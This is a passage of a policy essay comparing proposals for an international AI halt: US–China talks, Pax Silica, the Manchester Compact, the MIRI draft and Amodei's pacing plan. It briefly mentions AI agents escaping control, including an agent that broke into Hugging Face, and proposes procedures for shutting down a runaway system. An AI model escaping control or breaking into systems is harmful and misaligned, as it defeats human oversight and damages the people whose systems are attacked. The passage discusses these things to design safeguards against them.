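The conditional treaty and the pause button both mainly prevent future training. Neither is designed to find and stop an agent that has escaped.

### The US–China talks

The most important existing arrangement is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It does not require either country to stop AI. The White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

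The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI. The Trump administration uses the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The next exchange was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue met as a separate body that month. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without specifically defining it. An agreement to stop superintelligence would need a definition, or a substitute such as MIRI's limits on training.

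Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the clearest result of the meeting, and it extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries about nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts one use of AI but does not require either country to shut down any AI system, and neither has announced a way to check compliance.

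Washington and Beijing have completed parts of the first two of MIRI's six stages. They have a channel and a promise about military use, but they have not announced any exchange of lists of data centres or any notice of large training runs. They are also still competing over chips. The US government tightened its export controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and AsiaOne reported Bessent's view that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

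### Pax Silica, the Manchester Compact and a European treaty

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings together several governments that control parts of the chip supply chain. Japan and South Korea were among the first to join, and the Netherlands followed in June 2026. Its members promise to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power, and to protect sensitive technology. The group's purpose is to maintain the supply of chips among its members, who have no duty to halt AI.

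The group could still be useful in a crisis because its officials know one another and understand the supply chain. Its members could discuss jointly stopping chip production more easily within the group than at the UN. But China would probably distrust any halt that began with the group.

Britain plans to pursue an agreement with a wider membership, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the compact and, on 30 November 2026, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the British government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

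The proposed compact does not include an explicit duty to stop AI, though one could follow from its main principle, because a government can hardly claim that humans control a system if nobody can switch it off. The G20 includes the United States and China, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The compact might therefore produce common definitions and reporting rules sooner than a shutdown procedure.

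The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not require the party to impose one. It also excludes activities that protect national security, and China has not signed it.

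### The case for a binding agreement

The main argument for a binding agreement is that one careless developer could endanger everyone. A country that stopped alone would reduce the danger only until another caught up. Scher and colleagues add that governments need to halt development before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards they would have to control every copy of it as well as the training of new systems. The argument for stopping early is strongest for open-weight models.

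Barnett and Scher also argue that people who don't expect AI to escape human control should want the ability to stop it. The same monitoring could help against terrorists who use AI, for example. This is a good reason to register chips and prepare procedures, but it does not show that governments should halt development for decades.

Researchers disagree about how long a halt would need to last. Some hope that AI systems can soon do most of the work of making more capable AI safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be trustworthy or capable enough for this work. The group favors planning for a long halt because governments could end it early if safety research went well.

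### The case against

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, revealing some secrets to inspectors, imposing costs on industry and ending the American lead. Bessent regards that lead as the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. The United States could lose this protection if it halted and China cheated. But the lead does not protect Americans from their own companies' models, such as the OpenAI model that powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

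Critics also fear that governments would abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt, which include monitoring data centres, restricting research and tracking scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, a handful of people could control superintelligence. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because anyone else would be accepting guaranteed surveillance for a doubtful benefit. Time limits and independent courts would reduce the risk of abuse, but the draft has no expiry date, and China's courts answer to the ruling party.

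A treaty would also be slow, because the US Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Even after that, a president can sometimes withdraw without asking the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement with China more quickly, but the next president could quickly abandon it.

### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, whose company would be among those affected, wants national rules that slow development without a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

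Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Amodei's company, Anthropic, does have an interest in rules that new rivals would find expensive. But the proposal would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which would be an odd thing to seek merely to protect its market.

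The waiting periods would shrink the American lead if China had no similar rule. Three of them would total six to nine months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The lead would shrink by less than that, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Like Parrack's argument for a slowdown, the plan relies on the American advantage in computing power.

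The plan would not commit any other country. It would help a coordinated shutdown mainly by giving the US government clear power over domestic training, which it now lacks. Without that power, the United States could sign an agreement with China but have no lawful way to carry out its part.

### How the drafts and pacts measure up

The table applies the six conditions for a credible agreement to the MIRI draft and to the arrangements between the United States and China.

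| Condition | MIRI draft agreement | US–China arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | Numerical limits for training and chips, but none for a running system that does harm | No published definition of a serious incident |
| Action unless members stop it | Medium-sized training runs cannot begin without approval, but either council member can veto a power-off | No action follows automatically from an alert |
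| Rehearsed execution | Tests of monitoring before the agreement starts, but no shutdown drills | No drills announced |
| Shared costs | Council members pay for the technical body, but there is no common fund for countries or users that lose most | None |
| A penalty for default | Loss of chips, sanctions and possibly force, though the accused council member could probably block a joint decision | None |
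| Monitoring that no member can block | Permanent inspectors at declared sites, but either council member can block surprise inspections | None announced |

The MIRI draft is much stronger against other countries than against the two that would run it. Its most important defect is that either of the two can veto an inspection of a suspected site in its own territory. A small change could correct this by letting each council member demand a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory every year without a vote. The draft already allows up to 20 inspections per country, and each government could be allowed to order ten of them by itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop them.

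The compute pause button has the clearest trigger and could take effect without a vote, but only after chipmakers had built the necessary controls into their chips. The conditional treaty could start sooner because it relies on existing institutes. It is weakest when an institute orders a pause that a government has to enforce against its own leading company.

The US–China channel meets almost none of the conditions, though it is meant only to pass on warnings. Washington and Beijing could strengthen it without first settling the argument over a long halt. For instance, each could promise that if it lost control of one of its own systems and that system was attacking the other country, it would shut the system down and hand over the logs within hours. Neither would gain much by leaving such a system on. They could rehearse the procedure with a harmless test agent and learn from any failure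 which powers or contacts were missing.
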